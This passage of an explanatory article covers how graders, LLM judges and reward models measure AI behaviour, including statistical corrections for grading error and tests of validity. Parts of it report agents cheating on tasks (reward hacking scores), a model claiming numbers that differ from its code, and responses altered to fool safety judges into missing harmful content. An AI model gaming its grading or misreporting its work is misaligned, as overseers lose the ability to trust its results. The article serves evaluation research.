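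False alarms also make differences between models look smaller. Suppose one model misbehaves in 1% of runs and another in 2%. A grader that misses 5% of the bad runs and flags 5% of the good ones would report rates of 5.9% and 6.8%, so the second model would appear to misbehave about 15% more often than the first instead of twice as often.

Some of the lowest published cheating rates come from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. Its reward hacking score is the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 0.8% and GPT-6.2 Sol scored 1.1%. The tracker's front page doesn't describe how Gray Swan decides whether a run counts as cheating, or how often those decisions are wrong.

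If the grading had a false alarm rate of 1%, an agent that never cheated would score about 1%, so neither model's score would be evidence of cheating. The low scores do limit how high the false alarm rate could plausibly be. For example, Astra's 0.8% would be unlikely if the rate on its runs were 5%. But a low score doesn't rule out misses. If the grader caught only half of the cheating, a true rate of 1.6% would appear as 0.8%.

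Sampling error is large here too. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Gray Swan ran each variant of a scenario five times, and that the interval for Claude Opus 5.5's score of 4.1% runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. If each scenario had only one variant, there would be 125 runs, and each run would account for 0.8%. Sol's score of 1.1% isn't a multiple of 0.8%, so at least some scenarios must have more than one variant.

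When flags are rare, people can read all of them, and dismissing them unread is risky. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a benchmark on which Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in almost none of the runs in most environments. The few flagged runs looked at first like grader errors. Closer reading showed that the model had claimed to use slightly different numbers from those in its code, and the difference materially changed what the solution did.

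Another approach is to design tasks so that no judgment is necessary. Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, argues that both people and LLM judges can be unreliable at spotting reward hacking, and builds opportunities to cheat into coding tasks so that software can automatically detect when a model takes one. This should keep false alarms low, but the software could still miss other kinds of cheating.

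A team needs about 300 harmless outputs to show with 95% confidence that its grader's false alarm rate is below 1%, even if the grader flags none of them.

### Correcting an observed rate

If the error rates are known, a team can work backwards from the observed rate to the true one. Sensitivity is the share of bad outputs that the grader flags, or one minus the miss rate. Specificity is the share of good outputs that it passes, or one minus the false alarm rate. The flags consist of bad outputs that the grader caught and good outputs that it flagged by mistake:

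**observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)**

Collecting the terms that contain the true rate gives:

**observed rate = true rate × (sensitivity + specificity − 1) + (1 − specificity)**

And solving for the true rate:

**true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)**

Suppose a judge with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.90 flags 12% of a model's outputs as harmful. The true rate is (0.12 + 0.90 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.02 / 0.85, or about 2.4%. Out of 1,000 outputs, about 24 are harmful, and the judge flags 22 of them. It also flags 98 of the 976 harmless ones, so most of its 120 flags are false alarms.

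The table applies the formula to some of Gray Swan's published scores, using the same made-up grading error rates for every model, 5% for misses and 1% for false alarms.

| Model | Published score | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | below zero |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% | 0.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | 7.4% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | 65.7% |

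The correction hardly affects the comparison between the best and worst models, but it removes most of the difference between the top two. A corrected rate below zero means that the observed rate was lower than the assumed false alarm rate, either by chance or because the assumption is wrong.

The error rates used in the correction are also estimates. In the example with 12% flagged, suppose the team measured the specificity of 0.90 on 100 labelled harmless outputs. Its standard error is √(0.90 × 0.10 / 100) = 0.03. Near 0.90, each point of error in specificity moves the corrected rate by about 1.15 points, so uncertainty in specificity alone gives the corrected rate of 2.4% a standard error of about 3.4 points. The corrected rate would be zero if the specificity were 0.88 and 4.6% if it were 0.92.

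The other inputs add much less uncertainty. If the 12% came from 1,000 outputs, it would add a standard error of 1.2 points. A sensitivity measured on 100 harmful outputs would add less than 0.1 points, because harmful outputs are so rare that missing a few more barely changes the total. A team studying a rare failure should therefore use most of its labels for this correction on harmless outputs. It would need about 1,200 of them to reduce specificity's contribution to one point.

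### Error rates on new kinds of text

The correction also assumes that the grader makes errors at the same rates in the evaluation as on the labelled outputs. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) examines what happens when this assumption fails. Researchers often build a labelled set to study a judge's errors, so its share of bad outputs may be very different from the share in a realistic test.

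The formula above still works when the share of bad outputs changes, as long as sensitivity and specificity stay the same. But any method that assumes the same share of flags will be right can give very wrong results, since that share can change sharply, as it did for Inspector B when it fell from 96% to 11%.

Sensitivity and specificity can also change with the style of the responses. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) tested four open safety judges on 50 harmful and 50 harmless responses, using the majority verdict of three people as the reference. A language model then rewrote the responses in other styles. A human annotator's labels for the rewritten responses agreed almost perfectly with the original labels, so the harmfulness hadn't changed. The table gives the results for responses rewritten as stories.

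| Judge | Misses, original | Misses, story | False alarms, original | False alarms, story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 12% | 36% | 22% | 14% |
| ShieldGemma | 50% | 70% | 10% | 4% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4% | 2% | 12% | 18% |
| WildGuard | 2% | 12% | 12% | 6% |

With 50 responses of each kind, one response changes a rate by two percentage points, and the 95% interval for a miss rate of 12% runs from about 5% to 24%. The smaller changes may be due to chance, but the HarmBench classifier's misses tripled from 6 to 18. For three of the judges, misses rose while false alarms fell, which suggests that the story style made them more lenient as well as less accurate. Rewriting the responses as bullet points made little difference.

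This could distort a comparison between models. Suppose two models each give harmful answers 10% of the time, but the second writes in a narrative style. With these error rates, the HarmBench classifier would flag 28.6% of the first model's answers as harmful and 19.0% of the second's. If a researcher corrected the 19.0% using the error rates for the original style, the result would be −4.5%.

Deliberate manipulation had a larger effect. When Eiras and colleagues altered the responses to mislead the judges, without removing the harmful content, WildGuard went from missing 2% of the harmful responses to missing all of them. It had been the most accurate judge on the unaltered text, so high accuracy on ordinary responses does not guarantee that a judge will resist manipulation.

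For *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Schwinn and colleagues (2026) collected 6,642 human labels on the outputs of four models under five kinds of adversarial testing. On a balanced subset, where guessing would be right half the time, four safety judges did only slightly better than chance. The HarmBench classifier's accuracy on direct requests was 45% for one model's outputs and 58% for another's. Changing the score at which an output counts as harmful wouldn't have helped much. For one of the models, the judge JailJudge gave a random harmful output a higher score than a random harmless one only 48% to 64% of the time, depending on the attack.

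These results don't necessarily contradict the accuracy of over 90% that two judges reached in *Know Thy Judge*, because the two studies used very different samples. Schwinn and colleagues labelled only outputs that another judge, StrongREJECT, had flagged as harmful. People rated 1,437 of them harmful, which is 22% (the paper prints the percentages the wrong way round). This filter had removed the obvious refusals, and every harmless output left in the sample was a StrongREJECT false alarm, which makes it an extreme case of a salted sample. On all the outputs of these attacks, the judges would surely have had a far lower false-alarm rate. The study also can't show how many harmful outputs StrongREJECT missed.

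The human labelers also counted partial compliance as harmful, even if the information was wrong. A judge with a stricter definition of "harmful" would lose accuracy for that reason alone.

The finding matters most for tests that try the same request many times and count a failure if the judge flags any of the answers. If errors are independent and the false alarm rate is 1%, a model that never gives a harmful answer has a 10% chance of failing after 10 attempts and a 63% chance after 100, and is practically certain to fail after 1,000. One method in the study made up to 10,000 attempts per request. In one comparison, it appeared to be the most successful attack, but it became the least successful when Schwinn and colleagues multiplied each success rate by the share of flags that were correct. This adjustment removes false alarms but doesn't add back misses, so it tends to underestimate the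 success rate.

They recommend collecting several flagged answers to each request before concluding that a model has failed. They also offer a set of 41 requests on which judges are more accurate, averaging 70%. Using this set would make measurements more dependable but leave out the kinds of harm that judges are worst at recognising.

### Labelling a sample of the evaluation itself

The safest way to deal with changing error rates is to have people label a random sample of the same outputs the grader judges. The simplest form of prediction-powered inference takes the grader's rate on all the outputs and adds the average difference between the human labels and the grader's verdicts in the sample. Suppose the grader flags 12% of 10,000 outputs, and in a sample of 100 the grader flags 13 and people flag 3. The difference is −10 percentage points, so the estimate is 12 − 10 = 2%. This estimate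 is unbiased however poor the grader is, as long as the sample is random and the human labels are right.

It isn't necessarily precise, though. Every false alarm in the sample moves the estimate by a whole point, and a grader with many false alarms can make the result worse than the human labels alone. A tuned version avoids this by starting from the human labels and giving the grader less weight:

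**estimate = human rate in the sample + w × (grader's rate on all outputs − grader's rate in the sample)**

If the grader flags a smaller share of the sample than of the full set, the sample probably contains too few harmful outputs, and the second term adjusts for that. The best weight w depends on how closely the grader's verdicts follow the labels.

The table compares the methods for a true rate of 2.4% and a sensitivity of 0.95. It gives each method's standard error, in percentage points, with 100 human labels, assuming the grader has judged a very large number of outputs. For the correction formula, all 100 labels are on harmless outputs and the sensitivity is already known.

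| Method | Specificity 0.90 | Specificity 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Correction formula | 3.4 | 1.0 |
| Prediction-powered, simple | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| Human labels only | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Prediction-powered, tuned | 1.4 | 0.9 |

With a specificity of 0.90, the team would do better to ignore the grader than to use either of the first two methods, and even the tuned method gains very little. When the grader has judged many more outputs than people have, the share of human labels the tuned method saves is the square of the correlation between the grader's verdicts and those labels. That share is 16% at a specificity of 0.90 and 65% at 0.99.

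*Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that if a judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no correction method can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half. In the example, the model's "accuracy" is the share of its outputs that are harmless, which is 97.6%. The limit applies to a judge with a specificity of 0.90, which is right about 90% of the time, but not to one with a specificity of 0.99, which is right 98.9% of the time. As models become safer, a judge has to become more accurate to remain equally useful.

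Random sampling is also inefficient for rare failures. At a true rate of 2.4%, about one in eleven random samples of 100 outputs would contain no harmful ones. If the judge flags 120 of 1,000 outputs, people could instead read all 120 to remove the false alarms, then label a random sample of the other 880 to look for misses. If they read 300 of those and found nothing harmful, they could be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of the 880 were harmful, and therefore that the true rate was at most about 0.9 percentage points above the rate they had confirmed by reading the flagged outputs.

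## Validity: whether the grader measures the intended property

Construct validity is the degree to which differences in scores correspond to differences in the property a researcher wants to measure, such as harmfulness or honesty. *Undesirable Biases in NLP* (2022) gives this definition, which comes from psychology, where the property is called a construct. According to *Measurement Without Validity* (2026), AI evaluators have paid construct validity little attention.

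Reliability is how closely a grader's readings agree with each other, and bias is how far they differ on average from reference values. A grader can be reliable and have little bias but still lack validity, because the reference values may describe the wrong property.

Suppose a grader and human labellers both mark a reply as safe only if it refuses the request, and two models each respond to 100 dangerous requests.

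| Model | Refusals | Safe answers that don't refuse | Harmful answers | Safety score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 90 | 0 | 10 | 90% |
| Y | 60 | 38 | 2 | 60% |

Y's 38 safe answers might explain how to recognise poisoning and who to call. The grader gives the same verdict on every run and matches every label, so it would pass a gauge study and a bias study. But it ranks X as the safer model when X gives harmful answers five times as often as Y.

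AIAG's manual tells teams to verify that they are measuring the right variable before they study its variation. This check is often quick for a diameter but much harder for harmfulness.

Poor reliability limits validity because random errors weaken the correlation between scores and the intended property. Messing's single safety verdicts have a reliability of about 0.22, so their correlation with that property could be at most √0.22, or about 0.47. Better reliability raises this limit, but the actual correlation may still be far below it.

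*Undesirable Biases in NLP* points out that poor validity and poor reliability also need different repairs. A measure with poor validity may work well for another purpose. For example, the refusal grader would work well for measuring how often a model refuses harmless requests. If a measure has poor reliability, the idea behind it may be sound and only its execution needs work.

### Why agreement with the labels isn't enough

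Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, brought this way of thinking from the social sciences to computing. Applied to graders, the argument has four steps:

1. Nobody can observe harmfulness or honesty directly. Researchers infer them from things they can observe, such as the words in a reply.
2. A rubric is one way of making that inference, which Jacobs and Wallach call an operationalization. Every operationalization rests on assumptions. The refusal rubric assumes that a reply is safe only if it refuses.
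3. Labellers who follow the same rubric make the same assumptions.
4. Agreement between grader and labels therefore shows that the grader applies the rubric as people do. The agreement would be just as high if the assumptions were false.

The first step is stronger for some properties than for others. Jacobs and Wallach contrast height, which researchers can measure with a ruler, with socioeconomic status, which they have to infer from evidence such as income and education. Even measuring height requires decisions, such as whether to include shoes. Whether a reply reveals a particular password is more like height, and whether it is manipulative is more like socioeconomic status.

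The third step fails if the labellers don't use the rubric. Experts who say only whether a reply would worry them judge by their own understanding of harm, so their labels partly test the rubric, but they may understand harm differently from each other.

One of Jacobs and Wallach's examples is COMPAS, a system used in US courts to score a defendant's risk of reoffending. Its documentation defines reoffending as a new arrest within two years. Comparing the scores with arrest records would therefore show how well COMPAS predicts arrests. Someone who commits another crime without being caught would count as not having reoffended, and heavier policing of a neighbourhood could raise its measured reoffending rate even if nobody there behaved differently.

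### When a fixed definition is enough

An evaluator could object that much of this is irrelevant. A company that bans its chatbot from giving medical doses needs to know how often the chatbot gives them, and the ban defines what counts as a violation. A fixed definition also lets teams compare results without first agreeing on what harm is. Jacobs and Wallach themselves describe some measurements as "pragmatic", meaning that people design them to capture particular aspects of something for a particular purpose.

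The objection is right as long as the conclusion is only about the property as defined. "Model X refuses more dangerous requests than model Y" is true in the example above. But developers and their customers usually want to know which model is safer. To conclude that X is safer, they must also assume that models that refuse more dangerous requests are safer. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) therefore argues that researchers should assess the validity of LLM judges for each application.

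The relation between a measure and the property can change even when the measure's definition stays the same. Refusal rate may have tracked safety well when models could only refuse or comply. Once a developer teaches a model to give safe partial answers, its refusal rate falls, but its safety may not change. Training a model to score well on the measure can weaken the relation further.

Some disagreements about definitions are disagreements about values. Jacobs and Wallach argue this about fairness, which people understand in several conflicting ways, and harmfulness seems similar. Schwinn and colleagues counted partial compliance as harmful, but other teams could reasonably disagree, so each team has to choose a definition and state it.

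### Matching preferences and recognising correct answers

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges from nine providers on three benchmarks, collecting about 541,000 judgments. The title refers mainly to order bias. Qwen 3 8B had a test-retest reliability of 0.992, but the rate at which it chose the first answer differed by 19.2 percentage points from the 50% expected of an unbiased judge. A researcher can find this fault by swapping the answers, without checking whether the labels measure the right property, so "bias" is a clearer term for it than "lack of validity".

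Comparing the benchmarks is more informative about validity, because MT-Bench's labels record which answer human experts preferred, while JudgeBench's record which answer is objectively correct. The table gives each judge's kappa with the labels and its rank among the 21 judges.

| Judge | MT-Bench kappa | Rank | JudgeBench kappa | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.489 | 2 | 0.875 | 1 |
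| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.486 | 3 | 0.545 | 13 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.465 | 5 | 0.283 | 20 |
| GPT-4o | 0.451 | 8 | 0.309 | 18 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 0.430 | 17 | 0.715 | 5 |

Across all 21 judges, the rank correlation between the two benchmarks is about 0.50. A team that chose Llama for its agreement with human preferences would have a judge that is poor at telling correct answers from incorrect ones.

The changes in rank exaggerate the effect because the judges' kappas on MT-Bench are close together, ranging from 0.376 to 0.511. Llama and MiniMax are 12 places apart on MT-Bench but differ by only 0.035. On JudgeBench they differ by 0.432, which is far too much to be noise in 350 items.

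Some judges may do well on MT-Bench but poorly on JudgeBench because the two benchmarks measure different properties. JudgeBench may also be harder, so that weaker judges can handle MT-Bench's easier pairs but fail on JudgeBench's. Norman and colleagues also switched off reasoning for several models, which may have lowered those models' scores on JudgeBench's mathematics and coding questions. Whichever explanation is right, good agreement on one benchmark was weak evidence of good agreement on the other.

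### Whether judges follow their own criteria

A rubric often lists several criteria and asks for an overall verdict. If the verdict depends little on the criteria, the rubric poorly describes what the judge measures. Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025) tested this in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, using the 500 requests in the Arena-Hard Auto benchmark. Four judges compared each answer with a baseline model's answer on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, then gave an overall verdict. Feuer and colleagues used regression to predict the verdict from the five criterion scores.

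| Judge | Variance in verdicts that the criteria don't explain |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 26% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 45% |
| QwQ-32B, with reasoning | 52% |
| QwQ-32B, without reasoning | 60% to 61% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, with reasoning | 71% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, without reasoning | 87% to 90% |

Some of the unexplained variance is probably legitimate. The judges were instructed to weight each criterion according to the task, so correctness might matter most for a maths question and style for a poem. This variation is unexplained in a regression that uses the same weights for every question. The study also recorded "no preference" whenever it couldn't extract a score, which happened for about 13% to 17% of DeepSeek's scores in two of the main settings. Both issues make the 90% hard to interpret, but GPT-4o mini's figure was much lower with the same prompt. All four judges are old models, so the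 percentages may not apply to current ones.

Feuer and colleagues also found rank correlations above 0.93 between the scores for most pairs of criteria, and concluded that the judges could hardly tell the criteria apart. This would be a failure of discriminant validity, the requirement that measures of different properties give different results. But the evaluated models ranged from OPT-125M, a tiny model from 2022, to GPT-4. A much better model tends to be more correct, more complete and better written, so even a perfect judge's scores would have been correlated. A better test would use answers that differ on only one criterion, such as a correct answer written in two styles.

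Arena-Hard Auto's final ranking hides all this by converting the verdicts into Elo-style ratings, which use the chess method of estimating strength from wins and losses. After the conversion, the five criteria explained 99.8% of the variance in the ratings, which Feuer and colleagues see as a false appearance of certainty. Part of that high percentage comes from ordinary averaging, though, and five criteria can fit the ratings of a dozen or so models very closely even if the judge is poor.

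### More than one defensible label

A reply may have no single correct label. For example, a description of how a famous poisoner avoided detection could reasonably be labelled as history or as harmful advice. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) calls this rating indeterminacy. Unlike random errors in human labels, it remains no matter how careful the labellers are.

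Forcing people and judges to pick one label causes trouble because they may resolve the doubtful cases differently. Suppose people rate 100 replies and find 60 plainly harmless, 10 plainly harmful, and 30 for which either label is reasonable. They call those 30 harmless when forced to choose. Judge A also accepts both labels for the 30 but picks "harmful" when forced. Judge B accepts only "harmless" for them.

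| Comparison with people | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Each gives one label | 70% agreement | 100% agreement |
| Each gives every reasonable label | 100% agreement | 70% agreement |

A team using the usual validation would select Judge B. But if the team wants to block every reply that someone could reasonably call harmful, it should ask the judge for all reasonable labels and use Judge A. Judge A would identify all 40 such replies, and Judge B only 10.

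Guerdan and colleagues tested nine commercial LLMs as judges on 11 real rating tasks. Judges chosen using single labels performed up to 31% worse than those chosen using full sets of reasonable labels. Performance here means how well a judge does its intended task, such as deciding which outputs to block or estimating how many have some property.

In an earlier version of the study, Guerdan and colleagues asked each of eight judges about every item ten times in both formats. They estimated the probability that a judge that had picked the negative label would also have accepted the positive one. When the judges rated the fluency of summaries, this probability ranged from about 0.1 to 0.53. On the same task, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored best on one measure of agreement with people, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave the best estimate of the share of fluent summaries. Using GPT-3.5 Turbo instead added 28 percentage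 points to the error in that estimate.

The datasets held only single labels from people, so the researchers simulated which other labels those people would have accepted, using a range of assumptions based on the judges' own behaviour. The losses therefore show what could plausibly happen, and a study with real sets of human labels might find smaller ones.

The simplest remedy is to add a clearly defined "maybe" or "tie" option. Otherwise, labellers can mark every label they consider reasonable. A team that already has single labels can collect both single and multiple labels for a small sample. In the simulations, 100 such items worked almost as well as full data.

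A tie option helps only if the analysis keeps the ties. On MT-Bench, Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with people 84.9% of the time but had a kappa of only 0.511. Much of this gap probably comes from pairs with no clear winner, because the 84.9% excludes pairs that people called ties, while kappa apparently includes them. Norman and colleagues attribute the gap to chance agreement, but chance can't explain all of it. With three equally common labels, chance agreement would be about 33%, and 84.9% agreement would give a kappa of 0.77.

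### Checks that a gauge study leaves out

A gauge study can't test validity because it compares a grader's readings only with each other. Jacobs and Wallach distinguish seven kinds of evidence that can test it, and *Gender Stereotype Reinforcement* (2020), a study of search results, lists them. The table shows how a team might apply each kind to a harmfulness grader.

| Kind of validity | Question | Possible check |
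|---|---|---|
| Face | Does the measure look plausible? | Read the rubric alongside the replies with the highest scores |
| Content | Does it cover the whole property? | Look for kinds of harm that the rubric omits |
| Convergent | Does it agree with other measures of the property? | Compare it with experts who haven't seen the rubric |
| Discriminant | Does it also pick up other properties? | Score rude and polite versions of the same harmless reply |
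| Predictive | Does it predict other observable facts? | Compare scores with incidents after release |
| Hypothesis | Do the scores fit what researchers already know? | Score a model deliberately trained to be harmful |
| Consequential | What happens when people act on the scores? | Check whether blocking flagged replies withholds useful advice |

Convergent evidence is often the easiest to collect. Young, for example, compared three classifiers of faithful reasoning. Agreement between measures is less informative if they share a rubric, because they also share its mistakes.

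Software can automate part of the discriminant check. *Judge Reliability Harness* describes a tool that edits responses, sometimes preserving their meaning, which should leave the score the same, and sometimes changing their meaning, which should change the score. Edits that change the meaning would expose a judge that gives every response a 7, which a consistency test would miss. In preliminary experiments with four judges and four benchmarks, including tests of safety and misuse, no judge was reliable on every benchmark.

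Comparing grades with outcomes is the most direct check, but the outcomes may come too late. *ValueBlindBench* (2026) examines judges that score investment reasoning before the returns are known. It warns that using an untested judge in place of the missing returns replaces a known source of noise with an unknown bias. For harmful advice, waiting for the outcome would also be unethical. A chemist can sometimes check whether chemical instructions would work, which is one part of harmfulness. Incident reports cover only the harms that someone noticed and reported.

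How to fix a judge that disagrees with people depends on why it disagrees. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* tested seven models and found several kinds of failure. More detailed instructions helped judges that were sensitive to wording, and changing the rating scale could help those that perceived quality differently from people. Other judges seemed to assess something that people do not, and a team would need to find out what that is before trusting their scores.

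## Reward models: instruments that are also targets

Developers use a reward model to pick the best of several responses, or to train the model that writes them. Both uses favor the responses with the highest scores, so the favored responses tend to be ones whose scores are too high.

### From preferences to a score

Most reward models learn from pairs of responses to the same prompt, in which a person or another model has marked one response as better. The usual way to turn such choices into scores is the Bradley-Terry model of 1952, which Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, write as:

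**probability that A beats B = exp(score of A) / (exp(score of A) + exp(score of B))**

The probability that response A is preferred to response B is 1 / (1 + exp(score of B − score of A)), so only the difference between the scores matters. A difference of zero gives A a 50% chance, a one-point lead gives 73%, and a two-point lead gives 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. For each pair, it reduces log(1 + exp(rejected score − chosen score)), which is 0.69 when the scores are equal and 0.13 when the chosen response leads by two points.

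The scale has no natural zero. Adding 100 to every score doesn't change any of the predicted preference probabilities, as the survey *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026) points out. Because both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, you could also add a different constant for each prompt without changing them. A score of 3.1 for a poem and 1.4 for a chemistry answer therefore doesn't establish that the poem is the better response. *ResponseRank* (2025) makes the same point about subject areas. If the training pairs compare code only with code, the data don't support comparing code scores with those of other text.

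The unit is also hard to interpret. A one-point lead means that the higher-scoring response is predicted to win 73% of comparisons, so the gap measures how predictable the choice is. A trivial flaw such as a spelling mistake can produce a large gap if nearly everyone slightly prefers the version without it. Doubling every score would change the predicted probabilities but not the order of any two responses, so a benchmark that checks only the order doesn't test whether the unit is right.

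The arbitrary constants can make a gauge study greatly overstate reliability. Suppose the true differences between responses to the same prompt have a variance of 1, and so does the measurement error, so the reliability is 0.50. If the study pools responses to many prompts, and the prompts' constants add a variance of 8, the reliability appears to be 9 / 10, or 0.90. To avoid this, an analyst can subtract each prompt's average score before estimating the variance components.

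### Repeats that always agree

A conventional reward model has no random step when it scores a response, so a gauge study of a single one would estimate a repeat variance of about zero and a reliability of 1. (Generative reward models, which write out their reasoning before a verdict, can vary from run to run like any LLM judge.)

Chance enters during training, when the developer starts from partly random weights, shuffles the data, and uses one set of preferences out of many that could have been collected. To see how much this matters, a researcher has to retrain the reward model. The spread between the copies indicates how large the bias of any one copy could be.

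Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, measured how much scores vary between copies of a reward model, using little compute. They partly trained one reward model on about 50,000 preference pairs, froze its main network, and trained ten copies of the small final layer that produces the score. On four sets of test responses, the ten scores for the same response had a median variance of more than 3.8, or a standard deviation of about two points. A constant offset between copies would be harmless, so they also measured the difference between the scores of the better and worse response in each pair. That difference also varied substantially between copies.

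This could either overstate or understate the effect of full retraining. The copies shared nearly all of their weights, which should make them more alike. But the final layers trained for only half a pass through the data, so some of the disagreement may be left over from their random starting values.

*ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) retrained whole reward models with five random seeds and tested them on RewardBench 2. On questions with several equally good answers, the spread in scores was 0.072 across the five seeds and 0.008 across five runs with the same seed. Nearly all the variation therefore came from the seed rather than the hardware.

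Reward models disagree more on text unlike their training data. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) trained 25 reward models that performed about equally well on responses similar to their training data but diverged on other responses. They disagreed more when their underlying language models had also been trained from different random seeds. Reward models built with different recipes can differ even more. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) used ten open reward models to score possible one-word answers to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The rankings differed starkly, even between models from the same developer.

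### Rewording without changing the meaning

Rewording a response can also change its score, even when the meaning stays the same. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) altered the prompts and responses of RewardBench, an older and widely used benchmark, in 28 ways. Some changes were natural, such as paraphrases and typos, while others were deliberately awkward, such as putting ten quotation marks on each side of the text. Where a change might justify a lower score, *reWordBench* usually applied it to both responses, so the better one should still have scored higher.

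The table compares a reward model trained in the standard way with one also trained to give paraphrases similar scores. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Test set | Standard, original text | Standard, altered text | Paraphrase-trained, original text | Paraphrase-trained, altered text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% | 78.3% | 90.5% | 82.6% |
| Difficult chat | 70.6% | 54.1% | 66.4% | 57.7% |
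| Safety | 84.6% | 75.3% | 78.9% | 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 86.6% | 65.9% | 84.9% | 69.1% |

Paraphrasing alone lowered the standard model's accuracy by between 4.9 and 11.8 points. These net losses understate how often the preference flipped, because a pair that went from wrong to right cancels one that went from right to wrong. Some alterations barely affected accuracy but changed the scores a great deal, which matters in training because the size of a score affects how strongly the model learns from it.

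One alteration exposed a flaw in the benchmark's maths questions, where the right answer always appeared in a box and the wrong one always under a heading. When Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats, the accuracy of one leading reward model fell from over 95% to 73%. Of seven leading reward models that output a score, the one most accurate on the original text lost first place under 18 of the 28 alterations.

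The remedy also worked on alterations that weren't in the training data, but it lowered accuracy on the original text by 1.7 to 5.7 points. On safety, it lowered accuracy on the altered text too, perhaps because the preference data contained no safety examples. A team should therefore check both how much accuracy drops when the text is altered and how much remains.

### What benchmark accuracy predicts

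RewardBench 2 is harder than the original RewardBench, and leading models scored at least 20 points lower on it. It has 1,865 prompts, mostly new questions from real users. In five of its six areas, the reward model must pick the one good response out of four, so guessing gives 25%. The table shows the reward model with the highest average score in Malik and colleagues' results, and a general model prompted to act as a judge.

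| Area | Skywork-Reward-V2 (8B) | Gemini 2.5 Pro as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Factual accuracy | 84.6% | 75.5% |
| Following precise instructions | 66.3% | 61.9% |
| Maths | 77.6% | 89.8% |
| Safety | 96.7% | 88.1% |
| Staying on topic | 98.4% | 80.5% |
| Several right answers | 81.2% | 81.1% |

The last area is the closest to a gauge test. For a request such as "Name a color of the rainbow", the score depends partly on whether the gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the spread among the right ones. The safety figures need more caution because each safety item compares one response that doesn't comply with the request against three that do, so a reward model that always favoured refusals would do well.

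Malik and colleagues then checked whether RewardBench 2 scores predict how useful a reward model is. They had 113 reward models each choose the best of 16 responses to questions from seven other benchmarks. The correlation between a model's average RewardBench 2 score and the quality of the responses it chose was 0.87.

The link between benchmark scores and results was much weaker for training. Each of 17 reward models was used to train the same language model with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning method. Reward models with very low scores gave poor results, but those scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 gave about the same results as each other. Some of the highest-scoring reward models hardly helped because they were built on a different base model from the one being trained. The best reward model therefore depends on which model it will train.

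Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *R-Align*, found an even sharper contrast between two generative reward models. Qwen3-14B was 87.9% accurate and RRM-32B 88.5% accurate on a pairwise version of RewardBench 2, and their scores on two other benchmarks were also within a point of each other. The researchers then used each to train the same 8-billion-parameter model. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but the performance of the model trained with RRM-32B collapsed on other tests.

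A reward model can reach the right verdict for the wrong reason. For example, it might correctly prefer a sympathetic reply to someone whose presentation went badly, but justify the choice by the reply's bullet points. Training would then produce more bullet points. On RewardBench 2, 36.7% of RRM-32B's correct verdicts had an unsound reason, compared with 20.1% of Qwen3-14B's. A measure that counted only verdicts that were right for the right reason correlated at 0.92 to 0.96 with the results of training, while ordinary accuracy correlated at 0.22 to 0.38.

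Those correlations come from only a few reward models, some of which Lai and colleagues had trained to do well on the new measure. On one benchmark, the ordinary accuracies were also within about three points of each other, and a range that narrow weakens any correlation. The divergence between the two training runs is more convincing evidence than the correlation of 0.96.

Other studies also found that accuracy isn't enough. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) found that a higher RewardBench score didn't necessarily lead to better results after training, and that training with a 7-billion-parameter reward model raised rewards largely by making answers longer. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests whether reward models can follow individual users' tastes, reports a rank correlation of only 0.26 with best-of-n selection and 0.37 with PPO. Its correlations are very imprecise because they probably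 come from ranking only six reward models, which would explain why they are all multiples of 1/35.

Validation that pools responses to different prompts can also overstate how well a judge selects among responses to the same prompt. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg had GPT-5 score four responses to each of 5,000 prompts. The scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference labels across all responses, but only 0.27 among responses to the same prompt. Some prompts led to better responses than others, and the judge's scores reflected this, which raised the overall correlation but didn't help in choosing among responses to the same prompt. Picking the judge's highest-scored response for each prompt achieved only 21.0% of the improvement over random choice that perfect choices would have achieved.

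An easy test set hides a judge's difficulty in telling similar responses apart. When Landesberg added deliberately bad responses, the overall correlation rose to 0.82, although the judge did no better on the similar ones.

### Selecting on a noisy score

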